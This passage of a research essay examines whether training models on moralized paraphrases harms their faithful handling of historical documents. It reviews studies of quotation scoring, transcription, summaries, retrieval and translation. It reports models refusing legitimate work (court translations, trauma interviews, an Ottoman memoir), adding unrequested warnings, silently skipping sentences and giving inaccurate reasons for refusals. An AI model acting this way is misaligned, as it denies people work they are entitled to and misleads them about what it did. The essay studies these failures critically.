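A text of *L* characters contains *L* − 24 runs of 25 characters. Weller and colleagues scored real Wikipedia pages against Wikipedia and found an average of 99.9%. Other documents still averaged about 17%, because unrelated texts share some phrases. Even a difference in spacing or capitalization breaks a match, so the researchers treat the score as a lower bound on quotation.

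QUIP does not check who said the words. Suppose that an invented archive contains the sentence "Commissioner Adler stated that the villages must be emptied before the harvest", and that three models quote it:

| Speaker named | Words quoted | Edit distance | QUIP of the quotation | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | "the villages must be emptied before the harvest" | 0 of 8 words | 23/23 = 100% | Right |
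| Weiss | "the villages must be emptied before the harvest" | 0 of 8 words | 23/23 = 100% | Wrong |
| Adler | "the villages must be emptied after the harvest" | 1 of 8 words | 5/22 = 23% | Right |

The answer that attributes Adler's order to Weiss gets a perfect QUIP score. Even if the whole sentence is scored, including the name, the false sentence about Weiss and the villages scores 87% when the archive also contains "Commissioner Weiss stated that the roads were open", because 47 of its 54 runs then appear somewhere in the archive. Yet one wrong word in a short quotation lowers the score almost to the level of unrelated text.

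QUIP is more useful if the researcher calculates it twice, once against the originals and once against the moralized paraphrases. A model that presents the generator's wording as the commissioner's own would score low against the originals and high against the paraphrases. Edit distance would show only that the quotation was inaccurate, not where its words came from.

A model may have learned the wording even if its score is low. Weller and colleagues found that instructing models to rely on Wikipedia raised their overlap with it by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and the task. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to prefer whichever of its own answers quoted Wikipedia most. Its average QUIP score on one set of questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, although it was given no new documents to learn from. All five models therefore need identical prompts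 as well as identical post-training. The researcher can also give each model the words before a quotation and calculate the probability it assigns to the original continuation, as in the studies of memorized books. This can reveal partial learning in a model that never produces the whole passage.

### Scoring dates and descriptions

The researcher can mark dates much like the facts in a rewrite, as exact, approximate or wrong. An approximate date is true but less precise, such as "early 1942". Counting approximate answers as exact would hide the vagueness that moralized rewriting encourages, and counting them as wrong would treat cautious answers like false ones. The researcher should decide in advance how vague an answer can be and still count as approximate, perhaps by requiring at least the right year.

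To test characterization, at least two historians should independently code each document's genre, stance and intended audience from a fixed list before reading any of the models' answers. Coders who don't know which model wrote an answer can then code it from the same list. Genre, stance and audience need separate scores because a model could recognize a recruiting pamphlet but misidentify its intended audience.

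For stance, coders also need a separate code for answers that attribute the lesson's judgment to the document. A model trained on moralized paraphrases might, for example, describe the recruiting pamphlet as a warning against extremism. This error is the most specific to the method, and coders who marked answers only as right or wrong would count it together with all the others.

### Counting refusals

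A model may refuse to date a document even though it learned the date in training. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while their own models of the same size refused 13.6% to 17.2%. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3%, though attacks succeeded more often. About half of SafeLM's refusals therefore seem to have come from its original post-training rather than its pretraining.

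These results are less favourable than those in *Safety Pretraining*, which found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The studies used different prompts and compared SafeLM with different models, so both could be right. Some of the refusals are odd. When Li and colleagues asked SafeLM for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, it declined partly because the style was not "culturally appropriate".

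Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another refuses 30 and gets 42 of the remaining 70 right. Both are right 60% of the time when they answer, but the second gives only 42 correct answers. A tester should report accuracy on answered questions, accuracy on all questions, and the refusal rate, and should count "I don't know" as a separate category. Accuracy on answered questions can still mislead if a model mostly refuses the hard ones.

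Testing the base models first reduces this problem, because they can be given a sentence to complete, such as "The circular is dated", instead of a request they might refuse. Testing the chat versions next shows what answers a historian would get. The training sets should also leave out refusal dialogues, because otherwise the comparison couldn't separate their effect from that of the moralized paraphrases.

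*SSP-Bench* (2026) could help measure refusals. It includes a method for generating harmless questions about historical violence, based on examples such as "How many people died in the Rwandan genocide?" But the questions are about events, so they can't test whether a model reports a document accurately.

### How many questions and how many models

Suppose that the model trained on neutral paraphrases dates 60% of documents exactly and the one trained on moralized paraphrases dates 50%. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this drop (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of questions for each model is:

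*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller effects need far more questions, and detecting a drop from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530.

The 385 questions must be independent, so the simplest design is to ask for one date from each of 385 documents. Five questions about the same document provide less information than five about different documents. If the researcher asked five questions per document and the results within a document had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many questions, or 693.

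The formula assumes that the two models answer separate sets of questions. If both answer the same set, the researcher can ignore the questions that both get right or both get wrong and compare the rest, using McNemar's test. The number of questions then depends on how often the models disagree:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (share only the first gets right + share only the second gets right − 0.1²) ÷ 0.1²

| Only the neutral-paraphrase model is right | Only the moralized-paraphrase model is right | Questions needed |
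|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 385 |
| 20% | 10% | 228 |
| 15% | 5% | 150 |

In the first row, one model's success on a question doesn't help predict the other's, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. Real models will probably get many of the same questions wrong, which makes the lower rows more realistic. Nobody knows the overlap in advance, so 385 is still a sensible number to plan for.

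Asking more questions can't establish whether the training data caused the difference, because scores also vary between training runs on the same data. If the date scores from such runs had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. Averaging four runs of each kind would reduce this to 2.1. The generator should also rewrite the archive again for each run. Otherwise, the same chance omissions would affect all four models.

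Four runs for each of the five training sets would mean training 20 models. A researcher who can't train that many should do most of the repeat runs on the neutral and moralized paraphrases.

### What HistoricalMisinfo measures

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests how existing models describe 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, pairs a factual account of each event with a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. For example, the distorted account of the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, in the Urals, describes it as a small industrial accident.

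The model answered eleven types of prompt about each event, in forms such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label or a social media post. The prompts didn't request either account in the neutral condition, but explicitly requested the distortion in the second. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral prompts | Non-factual answers, distortion requested |
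|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, the models rarely presented the distortion as the truth. Judges gave non-factual answers this rating between 0.8% and 4.2% of the time. Omission was more common, and in 54.5% of the ratings for GPT-4.1-mini, the judges found that the answer softened or left out the worst facts. Grok-3-mini more often treated the two accounts as equally valid. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most accurate.

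The study tests part of the question, whether a model describes a contested event accurately and resists pressure to distort it. The softening resembles what a moralizing generator does to a harsh document. But Ortu and colleagues did not control what the models had trained on, so the results can't show whether training on moralized paraphrases makes softening more or less common. They also didn't test whether the models could quote or date documents.

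HistoricalMisinfo also measures truth, not fidelity to sources. If a user asks what Soviet officials said about Kyshtym, a faithful answer will resemble the distorted account, and a judge might mark it down for that. The high figures in the second condition need similar care, because a model that follows an instruction to write a misleading speech may still be able to state the facts correctly.

The scoring is reasonable for a first attempt. Five people rated a sample of 30 answers, and the judge models' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time. No professional historians took part, and seven countries supply 84.2% of the events. Some prompts are too vague. One was for a museum label about a "significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym, and the model invented a dam failure. The error may have come from the vague prompt rather than a lack of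 knowledge about Kyshtym.

### What outsiders can test now

Anyone with a suitable computer can already run part of the experiment. On Hugging Face, locuslab has published 180 models, including a base model whose name contains "all_raw_folders" and "600B", which suggests training on 600 billion tokens of unaltered text. The SafeLM base model has the same architecture and token count. A tester could have both complete the same sentences about dates, speakers and documents.

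A tester could find historical pages with different safety scores in the 176 million rows of annotated web text on the same page. Pages scored 0 stayed unaltered, so they provide a control. If SafeLM did worse than the raw-text model on facts from pages scored 1 to 3 but equally well on facts from pages scored 0, rewriting would be a plausible cause. Some of those facts will also appear on other pages, which would shrink the difference. Running HistoricalMisinfo on the chat versions would show whether SafeLM softens its accounts of events more often than the raw-text model does.

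With 1.7 billion parameters, these models retain little about obscure documents, so the questions should cover facts that appear on many pages. For quotations, measuring the probability each model assigns to the original wording will probably reveal more than asking it to reproduce the quotation. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* lists a single random seed, 42, so a small difference between the two models could be due to chance.

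Models from Minder and colleagues cover deletion, another part of the design. The model card for dlab-spp's *filtered-1.7b-base* describes training on about 100 billion tokens with the harmful documents masked, so the documents served as context but the model was not trained to predict them. Comparing this model with their ordinary one would give a rough idea of what a model loses through deletion. Comparing it with SafeLM would be much less informative, because the two were trained on different web text and very different amounts of it. Neither project describes a model trained on neutral paraphrases in place of the originals, so comparing the released models can't separate the effect of moralizing from the effect of paraphrasing.

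The filtered model could still reduce the compute needed for that test. Its developers published copies from ten points in training, including one after about 88.5 billion tokens. A researcher could train five models from that copy, each on the remaining 11.5 billion tokens together with one of the five versions of an invented archive. The published files don't allow an exact continuation of the original run, but all five models would restart in the same way. The findings would apply most directly to documents introduced late in training, and a full run might give different results.

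## Using the model with the document in front of it

Pasting the Wannsee Protocol into the prompt means a model doesn't have to recall it, but the model can still depart from the text. It may correct a spelling, soften a phrase, skip a passage, add a warning or refuse the task.

Training on moralized paraphrases could plausibly strengthen these habits, since the paraphrases themselves soften, omit and comment. None of the studies below isolates that cause. The commercial and open models they cover differ in training data and post-training, and some have a separate safety filter. Any of these could produce the same behaviour. To test the effect of the paraphrases alone, a researcher could give all five models from the matched comparison the same documents to copy and summarize. Until someone does, the studies are mainly useful for showing users what to check.

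### Copying a page

Copying is the simplest task to judge because any disagreement can be settled by checking the page. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares nine tools, though it seems to count Google's Gemini twice, once for each of two prompts. The consortium, which promotes accessible books for people who can't read ordinary print, ran them on a 317-page PDF, the final report of the Canadian commission on the April 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

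The testers matched 1,404 blocks of text, about 70,000 words, between Gemini Flash 3.5's output and a reference copy, and compared them word by word. The output differed from the reference in 3.34% of words, but most of these differences were errors in the reference. The testers had taken the reference from the text stored inside the PDF, which had "COvID" for "COVID" and hundreds of words broken by hyphens. When they checked against the printed page, they found only four real errors in Gemini's output.

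Three of Gemini's four changes were corrections. It changed the typo "theme" to "them", "would came back" to "would come back", and the spelling of a Mi'kmaq name. The fourth turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". The testers had described the layout in detail in their prompt but had not asked for an exact copy, so they added a rule to transcribe character for character, even where the text was clearly wrong. In five runs with the new prompt, Gemini made zero to two errors per run. It got the surname right every time, and the remaining errors were small changes to grammar and to the spelling of Mi'kmaq names.

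| Tool | Uses a language model? | Errors the testers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | No | 7 accented or foreign letters, or 1 with French switched on |
| Gemini, original prompt | Yes | 4 |
| Gemini, verbatim prompt | Yes | 0 to 2 per run |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Yes | 8 to 12 per run, including missing digits |
| Marker | Yes | 7 corrections in every run, such as "denturist" to "dentist", and some misread letters |
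| Mistral OCR | Yes | "Portuguese" for Portapique in every run, and some smaller changes |
| Equalify Reflow | Yes | About 260 altered quotation marks per run, one corrected typo and up to 3 paraphrases |

Adobe Acrobat and MuPDF, the two tools missing from the table, only extract the text stored in the PDF, so they reproduced its faults.

Mistral OCR changed "Portapique," the name of the community where the shootings began, to "Portuguese" between three and five times in each of five runs. A user who ran the tool twice and saw "Portuguese" both times might think it was correct. Comparing the output with ABBYY's would have exposed the error, because ABBYY recognizes letters without predicting words. Equalify Reflow's mistakes varied more. In one run it moved an event from Highway 4 to Highway 2, and in another it changed "reading" to "hearing" in a passage about a woman who "had been reading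 about the shootings."

None of the reported errors softens the violence or adds a moral, although the document describes a massacre. Most replace an unusual word with a more common one, as one would expect from software that predicts text. Such errors are still a problem for historians of atrocity, because their sources are full of coined terms, slang and inconsistent spellings. For example, a tool that standardized the two spellings of Isaac McGhie's name in the Minnesota catalogue record would hide the archive's mistake.

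Four errors in 317 pages is about one every 79 pages, so Gemini would probably copy the fifteen pages of the Wannsee minutes without error. That estimate is optimistic, because the Canadian report is clean modern print and the comparison left out tables and short lines. Handwriting is harder to transcribe. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives, built partly on the papers of John Henry McCray, many of them handwritten. Language models produced transcripts that were fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places. The developers concluded that losing information was better than inventing it. That seems right for any archive, because a historian can check the original page when a transcript has a gap, but has no reason to question a plausible name.

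### Summarizing testimony

A summary has to leave out most of a document, so it is harder to say when a model has left out too much. Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarize testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995, and published the results in the journal *Rethinking History*. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, the publisher's press release, reports, for example, that ChatGPT's summary didn't mention that the mother of seven-year-old Luisa D. cut her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood for moisture.

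Burzlaff's method was close reading by a specialist who knew the testimonies, which is a good way to find out what kind of detail disappears. An automatic metric would probably have scored the summary highly for covering the main events, and a list of key points might not have included the mother's finger. Burzlaff argues that ChatGPT produces coherent accounts but handles contradiction badly, and that a tool that fails on Holocaust testimony will distort less extreme histories too.

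The study can't show how often such omissions happen. The press release doesn't give the number of testimonies, the version of ChatGPT or the prompt, and it mentions no comparison with summaries by people. ChatGPT may have dropped the passage because its post-training discouraged graphic detail, or because the summary was short. Asking for the most important physical details might have brought the passage back. This evidence therefore doesn't establish Burzlaff's broader conclusion that AI lacks the ability to capture human suffering. The omission is still a practical problem, because a historian who hasn't read the testimony wouldn't know to ask about the blood.

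Another study of survivors' accounts, *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026), did count what the models left out. It used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violence in the Washington area. The interviews lasted about an hour and averaged 11,500 words, so a 500-word summary would be about 4% as long as the original. The researchers mostly gave the models short excerpts rather than whole interviews, and asked for a list of themes in each. Across 118 versions of the experiment, the models refused an average of 44% of the requests.

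The models usually objected that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. Explicit language and Black American slang also led to refusals, and one racial slur, which the men did not use as an insult, almost always led to a refusal. This happened even though the prompts described the task as an anthropologist's analysis of survivors' experiences. The models ignored up to 65% of what some of the men had described.

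This was hard to see in the finished lists of themes. For each model, the best version of the experiment matched all 11 main themes that human coders had identified. The models had proposed about 3,000 and 7,000 themes, so some were bound to match. But Zhu and colleagues also found no correlation between the refusal rate and the quality of the results. A researcher could therefore get a complete-looking list from a model that had refused nearly half of the excerpts.

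The models also invented details. One theme from the smaller model was "Gang Affiliation Codes: Blood Gangs", but the excerpts behind it were mainly about injuries and fights. The invented detail fits a stereotype, as did the trees in the Duluth rewrite.

These models had 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may well refuse far less. The result still matters for rewriting because the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also wrote the moral education articles in *Safety Pretraining*. Anyone who checks those articles against their sources should look for passages that the model skipped or refused to handle.

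### Answering questions from an archive

When an archive uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), its software chooses which documents go into the prompt, and the answer also depends on that choice. Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, tested how RAG affects the perspective of an answer. They collected documents about Napoleon in English, French and Dutch. *Video for LREC paper* (2026), a note on Mahadeshwar's website, dates these documents to between 1805 and 1819. Three Qwen3 models answered ten questions with and without the documents.

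Without retrieval, the answers in the three languages gave much the same "flattened" view of Napoleon. With retrieval, the perspectives became more varied, in different ways in each language. Similarity scores, including BERTScore, mostly did not detect the change. The researchers found it by analysing semantic frames, the types of situation that words bring to mind. "Napoleon invaded Spain" and "Napoleon intervened in Spain" can describe the same march, but only the first presents it as an attack.

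Mahadeshwar and colleagues conclude that retrieval changes an answer's perspective. This helps a historian who wants to know what people thought in 1810, because a uniform modern view would hide it. But if a library owns mostly British pamphlets, its assistant will probably give a British view of Napoleon, and a reader may take it for the history of the period. The researchers warn of this risk, but varied perspectives alone don't show which answers were accurate or balanced. The study also covers only Napoleon, ten questions and one family of models.

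The remedy is mostly to attribute claims to their sources, as with Bühler's claims in the Wannsee minutes. Writing "A British pamphlet of 1810 calls Napoleon a tyrant" shows the reader whose view it is. Adding moral comment, such as a paragraph on the evils of conquest, would not fix the problem, because the assistant would still be working only from the British pamphlets.

Archives can also control which sources reach the model. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes a system that reserves a quota of sources for each part of the period under study, so that one well-documented year can't crowd out the rest. The system also separates finding the sources from interpreting them, so the historian can inspect the selection before the model writes anything. *TRACE* (2026) reviews earlier systems and reports that searching by meaning often fails on historical vocabulary, where searching for the exact words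 works better. Someone looking for orders to kill in Nazi files should therefore search for *Sonderbehandlung* as well as "murder".

Even a perfect search doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives* (2025) found that models still made things up when the researchers gave them the right passages directly.

### Refusals and unwanted warnings

Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, including some that describe sexual offences in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) turned 100 such passages into 5,200 requests in four languages and sent each request three times to five open models.

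| Model | Refused to summarize | Refused to translate | Added a warning to summary | Added a warning to translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, and to 41.2% of those into English. Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that court staff could see such comments as an attempt to influence their view of a case. In an archive, someone could also later mistake the warning for part of the document. Qwen translated the same passages without any refusals or warnings, so neither is inevitable. The researchers also tried to measure sanitization, meaning softened content, but the ratings from their three judge models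 didn't agree, so there is no score for the behavior most relevant to historians.

Telling Llama in one sentence that it was working for the court halved its refusals on a set of difficult requests. Refusals were more likely when the instruction was in the language of the source than when it was in the language of the translation. About 27% of the variation came from differences between responses to identical requests, so it is often worth trying again.

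Repeating a request doesn't always help. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier who spent eleven years as a prisoner in Austria, one sentence at a time. Gemini left 208 of 755 sentences untranslated. A second attempt recovered 34, leaving 174 (23%) missing. With a German version of the memoir, 19% were still missing after two attempts, so the obscurity of Ottoman Turkish can't be the main reason for the gaps.

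Flags for sexual content clustered around Osman's relationship with an Austrian noblewoman, and flags for dangerous content were more common around his capture and escape. The incomplete translation would therefore make Osman's life seem tamer than he described it. The immediate cause in this case was a set of safety ratings that Google applied to each request, and a developer could change those without retraining the model. Gemini 1.5 is an old model, so the 23% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

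Refusals also change over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a tool that regularly asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages. On average, the systems they tested refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the pages. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion that September. Neither change was publicly announced. The stated reasons for refusals were not always reliable. GPT-4.1's refusals often cited page length, although it repeated longer pages, and it sometimes refused again after the researchers shortened the text.

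*Safety Pretraining* is the only one of these studies that tested a model known to have trained on moralized paraphrases. Refusals did not increase on its 300 harmless requests, which came from a collection called PHTest. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into four groups: helpful, unhelpful but compliant, partly refused and fully refused. The paper's introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but its results don't show them.

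With 300 requests, the test could have missed a moderate effect. If both models refused about 15% of the time, the difference between them would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so a real increase of four or five points could easily look like chance.

The test also has little bearing on archival work. PHTest requests sound harmful but are not, whereas a request to transcribe a manifesto contains real hate speech and has a legitimate purpose. A model could answer every question about extremism and still refuse to transcribe the manifesto. A judge using the four groups would also miss a translation that left out the worst paragraph, unless the judge compared the translation with the original. A better test would supply documents with different levels of hateful language, ask for a copy, a translation and a summary of each, and count missing sentences and unrequested comments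 as well as refusals.

### Recognizing hateful and extremist text

In content moderation, the model nearly always has the text in front of it, because the job is to judge a particular post. But it still needs knowledge from training to understand any code words in the post, and a model trained on fewer hateful texts may be worse at recognizing them.

Earlier research supports this. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that removing toxic text before pretraining made models worse at identifying toxicity, a result that *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) recounts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding toxic text. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%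 in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture.

The more 4chan text a model trained on, the better it detected toxic statements. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity were also slightly more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the one with none. The 4chan text did make the models' own writing more toxic. With 10% from 4chan, average toxicity on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But when the researchers weakly adjusted the models' internal activity to discourage toxic output, the score fell to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained only on clean text. A developer may therefore be able to train a model that recognizes hate without making the model hateful.

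This is good evidence about leaving toxic text out, though the models given more 4chan text also trained on more text overall. It is weaker evidence about moralized paraphrases, which keep the subject and add a judgment. A model trained on them might learn that antisemitism is wrong but get little exposure to how antisemites write.

Later training can make up some of the difference. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested models on statements about social groups. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B labelled 53% of the harmless statements toxic, while the version trained to follow instructions labelled only 1% of them toxic, and neither missed any toxic ones. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the difference came from later training, but the comparison can't show whether later training would make up for vocabulary missing from pretraining.

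A model trained on sanitized text may handle general hostility and coded language differently. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats kept that knowledge out of a model even when someone later tried to train it back in, but that filtering did not protect against toxicity in the same way. The paper tentatively suggests that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. If that is right, a model trained on sanitized text would probably still recognize open contempt, but might not know that a particular number or cartoon is a neo-Nazi signal. Moderators can reduce this problem by keeping an up-to-date glossary of code words in the prompt.

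Models can also make the opposite mistake and flag reports about extremism as extremist. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched 200,000 documents sampled from Dolma, a large public training corpus, for extremist writing. Gemma 4 selected candidates, GPT-4o mini checked them, and Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, read 30 of those that passed. Ten were extremist and six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. Four were news articles about extremist or terrorist events, and one was an argument against extremism. Thirty texts are too few for a precise error rate, but both models mistook some reports of extremism for examples of it.

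The same could happen to a museum caption about the Wannsee Conference. It is unknown whether moralized training makes this confusion more or less common. The lessons discuss hateful ideas to condemn them, so they might give a model useful practice with that distinction, but they might also teach it to always refuse certain subjects. Nikolaev and Mattheis treat it as an open question whether to remove extremist text from training data or keep it with proper context.

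### A routine for each kind of user

All three groups should have the model copy the document's text before interpreting it. If one prompt asks for a translation, a summary and an opinion, a misreading of the text carries over into everything else, and the user can't tell where the error began.

For a historian with a scanned document, the work could go like this:

1. Save the image with its archive reference, and keep it as the authority for every later dispute.
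2. Ask only for a transcription, with errors and odd spellings left as they are and a mark wherever the text is illegible.
3. Run the same image through a traditional text-recognition program, and have software list the differences between the two transcripts.
4. Check each difference against the image, and check all names, dates and numbers even where the transcripts agree.
5. Start a new conversation with the corrected transcript, and ask for an interpretation that supports each claim with a quotation and a page number.
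6. Have software search the transcript for every quotation in the answer.

The search in the last step can ignore line breaks, hyphens at the ends of lines and the shape of quotation marks, but it should treat any other difference as a possible error. If a model claimed that the Wannsee minutes use the word *Sonderbehandlung*, a search of the German text would not find it. A search wouldn't catch a real quotation attributed to the wrong official, so the historian still has to check the speaker.

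A moderator can follow a shorter version of this. The model first copies the exact words in the post that might break a rule, and software confirms that they are there. Only after that check, the model interprets the words and classifies the writer as using, quoting or criticizing them. If the model refuses, a person should decide, because a refusal is not evidence that the post breaks a rule. Moderators should also keep a set of posts with known answers, including news reports, museum captions and coded insults, and retest the model on them whenever the supplier changes it.

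Everyone should record refusals, skipped sentences and unwanted warnings, with the date, the model version, the full prompt and the passage. Skipped sentences and warnings are easy to overlook in a long document. Comparing the number of sentences in the source with the number in the translation will catch the larger gaps.

For researchers who study language, this record of refusals is part of the data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 letters contain a certain slur, and that a model refuses half of those letters but only 5% of the others. It will process 100 letters with the slur and 760 without it, so the slur will seem to appear in 11.6% of the letters instead of 20%. Processing more letters wouldn't correct this, because the model would still refuse letters with the slur more often. The researcher has to read the refused letters or process them with a different tool, and should publish the refusal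 rates with the results.

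## Keeping both the moral frame and the record

Although users can check a model's answer against a document, only the developer can change what the model learns from it. Developers have several ways to keep both the moral lesson and the record, most of which add just one step to an existing pipeline. No published study seems to have compared how well the resulting models report sources, so the evidence for each option comes mostly from experiments with other material.

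### The original beside its rewrite

The simplest change is to train on both the original text and its moralized paraphrase. In SynPro, Yu and Xiong add the rewrites to the corpus and keep every original page. If a developer did the same with a manifesto, the model would train on the author's exact words and on an explanation of what is wrong with them.

A corpus can contain plenty of original text and still lack the original version of a particular document. For RePro, Yu and Xiong mixed original and rewritten text in equal parts, but the originals came only from the top tenth or so of the pool, as rated by a quality filter. A clumsily written page could enter the corpus only as a rewrite. Petitions, circulars and badly scanned testimony would often fall into that group.

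A model trained on the originals may learn propaganda word for word, and a chatbot can repeat a slogan to far more people than an archive reaches. How much this matters depends on the text. If a manifesto includes instructions for making a bomb, the developer can cut the instructions, mark the gap and keep the rest. The evidence on hateful passages is less alarming, because weak steering more than offset the extra toxicity of the models trained partly on 4chan posts. But those models were small, and nobody has repeated the test with hateful documents and moral commentary side by side.

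### The critical edition of *Mein Kampf*

Historians faced a similar choice over Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Bavaria held the copyright and used it to block German reprints until it expired at the end of 2015. The journalist Patrick Bahners (2017) reports in *An Unnecessary Undertaking?* that the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published the whole text on January 8, 2016, in two volumes of almost 2,000 pages with more than 3,500 notes. The work took a team of historians several years, according to the institute's *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A Critical Edition*.

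The layout keeps Hitler's words apart from the editors'. *Mein Kampf: a new edition* (Umbach, 2016) describes a page with Hitler's text to the right of centre. Notes on changes between editions are at the far right, and notes that correct errors, fill gaps and trace ideas run down the left and along the bottom. In *Hitler, Mein Kampf*, the institute's director, Andreas Wirsching (2017), writes that readers can't take in a single page without noticing the commentary. The edition also reproduces the original page numbers, so scholars can cite the original from it.

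In one of Wirsching's examples, Hitler insists in the second volume "that only the soil can be Germanized, not the people". On February 3, 1933, days after becoming chancellor, he told Germany's military leaders almost exactly the same thing. A historian can connect the two statements because the wording is so close. A paraphrase such as "Hitler wanted to conquer land in the East" would fit many of his speeches and omit that he wanted the land without its inhabitants.

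The notes also correct lies without removing them. Hitler claims to have spent five years in Vienna in misery, earning his bread as a labourer and then as a painter. Wirsching points out that Hitler had orphan's benefits and family money, enough to live without looking for regular work. A rewrite that replaced the claim with the correction would hide that Hitler invented a harder youth for himself.

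Charlotte Knobloch, the leader of Munich's Jewish community, called the book a Pandora's box, and Bavaria's premier withdrew state funding for the project after protests from survivors. The literary scholar Jeremy Adler (2017), in *Absolute Evil*, argues that critical editions are for great works, and that printing a book in order to reject it goes against the whole tradition of editing. Steinweis (2017), in *Response to Jeremy Adler*, answers that the idea of "absolute evil" explains nothing and discourages research. Adler's objection is largely about the honour an edition confers, which hardly applies to a training corpus.

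Developers should take Bahners's complaint more seriously. He accepts that editors must correct an author's myths about himself, but objects that these editors also refute statements that are obviously ideological. A generator model instructed to condemn every paragraph would do the same, and the training text could end up containing more condemnation than material from the original document.

Commentary doesn't control who reads the text either. In DW's *New 'Mein Kampf' will shed light on Hitler, Nazis* (2015), Wirsching said the edition was aimed particularly at historical researchers. About a year after the edition came out, Adler's *Absolute Evil Cannot be Neutralized* (2017) put sales at 85,000 copies.

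The institute's first edition of historical sources, published in 1951, was a collection of Hitler's table talk without notes. The philosopher Hannah Arendt complained in a review that it let Hitler speak "freely and without contradiction", and the editor had to leave the institute's advisory board. The same complaint could be made about a corpus of original sources without notes.

A language model trains on a single stream of text, so a developer has to turn the margins of the page into labels. A passage from the Wannsee Protocol might look like this:

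| Label | Training text |
|---|---|
| Source | Minutes of the Wannsee Conference, January 20, 1942, prepared by Adolf Eichmann |
| Original wording | "durch natürliche Verminderung" |
| Translation | "through natural reduction" |
| Editor's note | The phrase refers to deaths from forced labour. The German minutes contain no word for killing. |

Software can compare the original wording with the document letter by letter, which it can't do with a paraphrase. A generator model would have to write most of the notes, since historians needed years to annotate one book, and some of the model's notes would be wrong. But a wrong note beside the original does less damage than a wrong paraphrase that replaces it. Minder and colleagues inserted moral reflections into ordinary documents, which is close to this design, but they didn't test whether the models could tell the reflections from the documents.

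### Harmfulness tags

*Safety Pretraining* includes a form of annotation that takes much less work. It inserts a special marker, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in unsafe text. The markers amount to 5% of the text's length. Safe text never contains one, so the model learns to predict the marker only in unsafe passages.

A procedure called Safe Beam Search uses this expectation when the model writes. It keeps several continuations and, at each step, extends them with likely next tokens. For each result, it calculates the probability that the marker would come next, then discards the half where the marker is most likely. From the rest, it keeps the continuations with the highest probability under the model.

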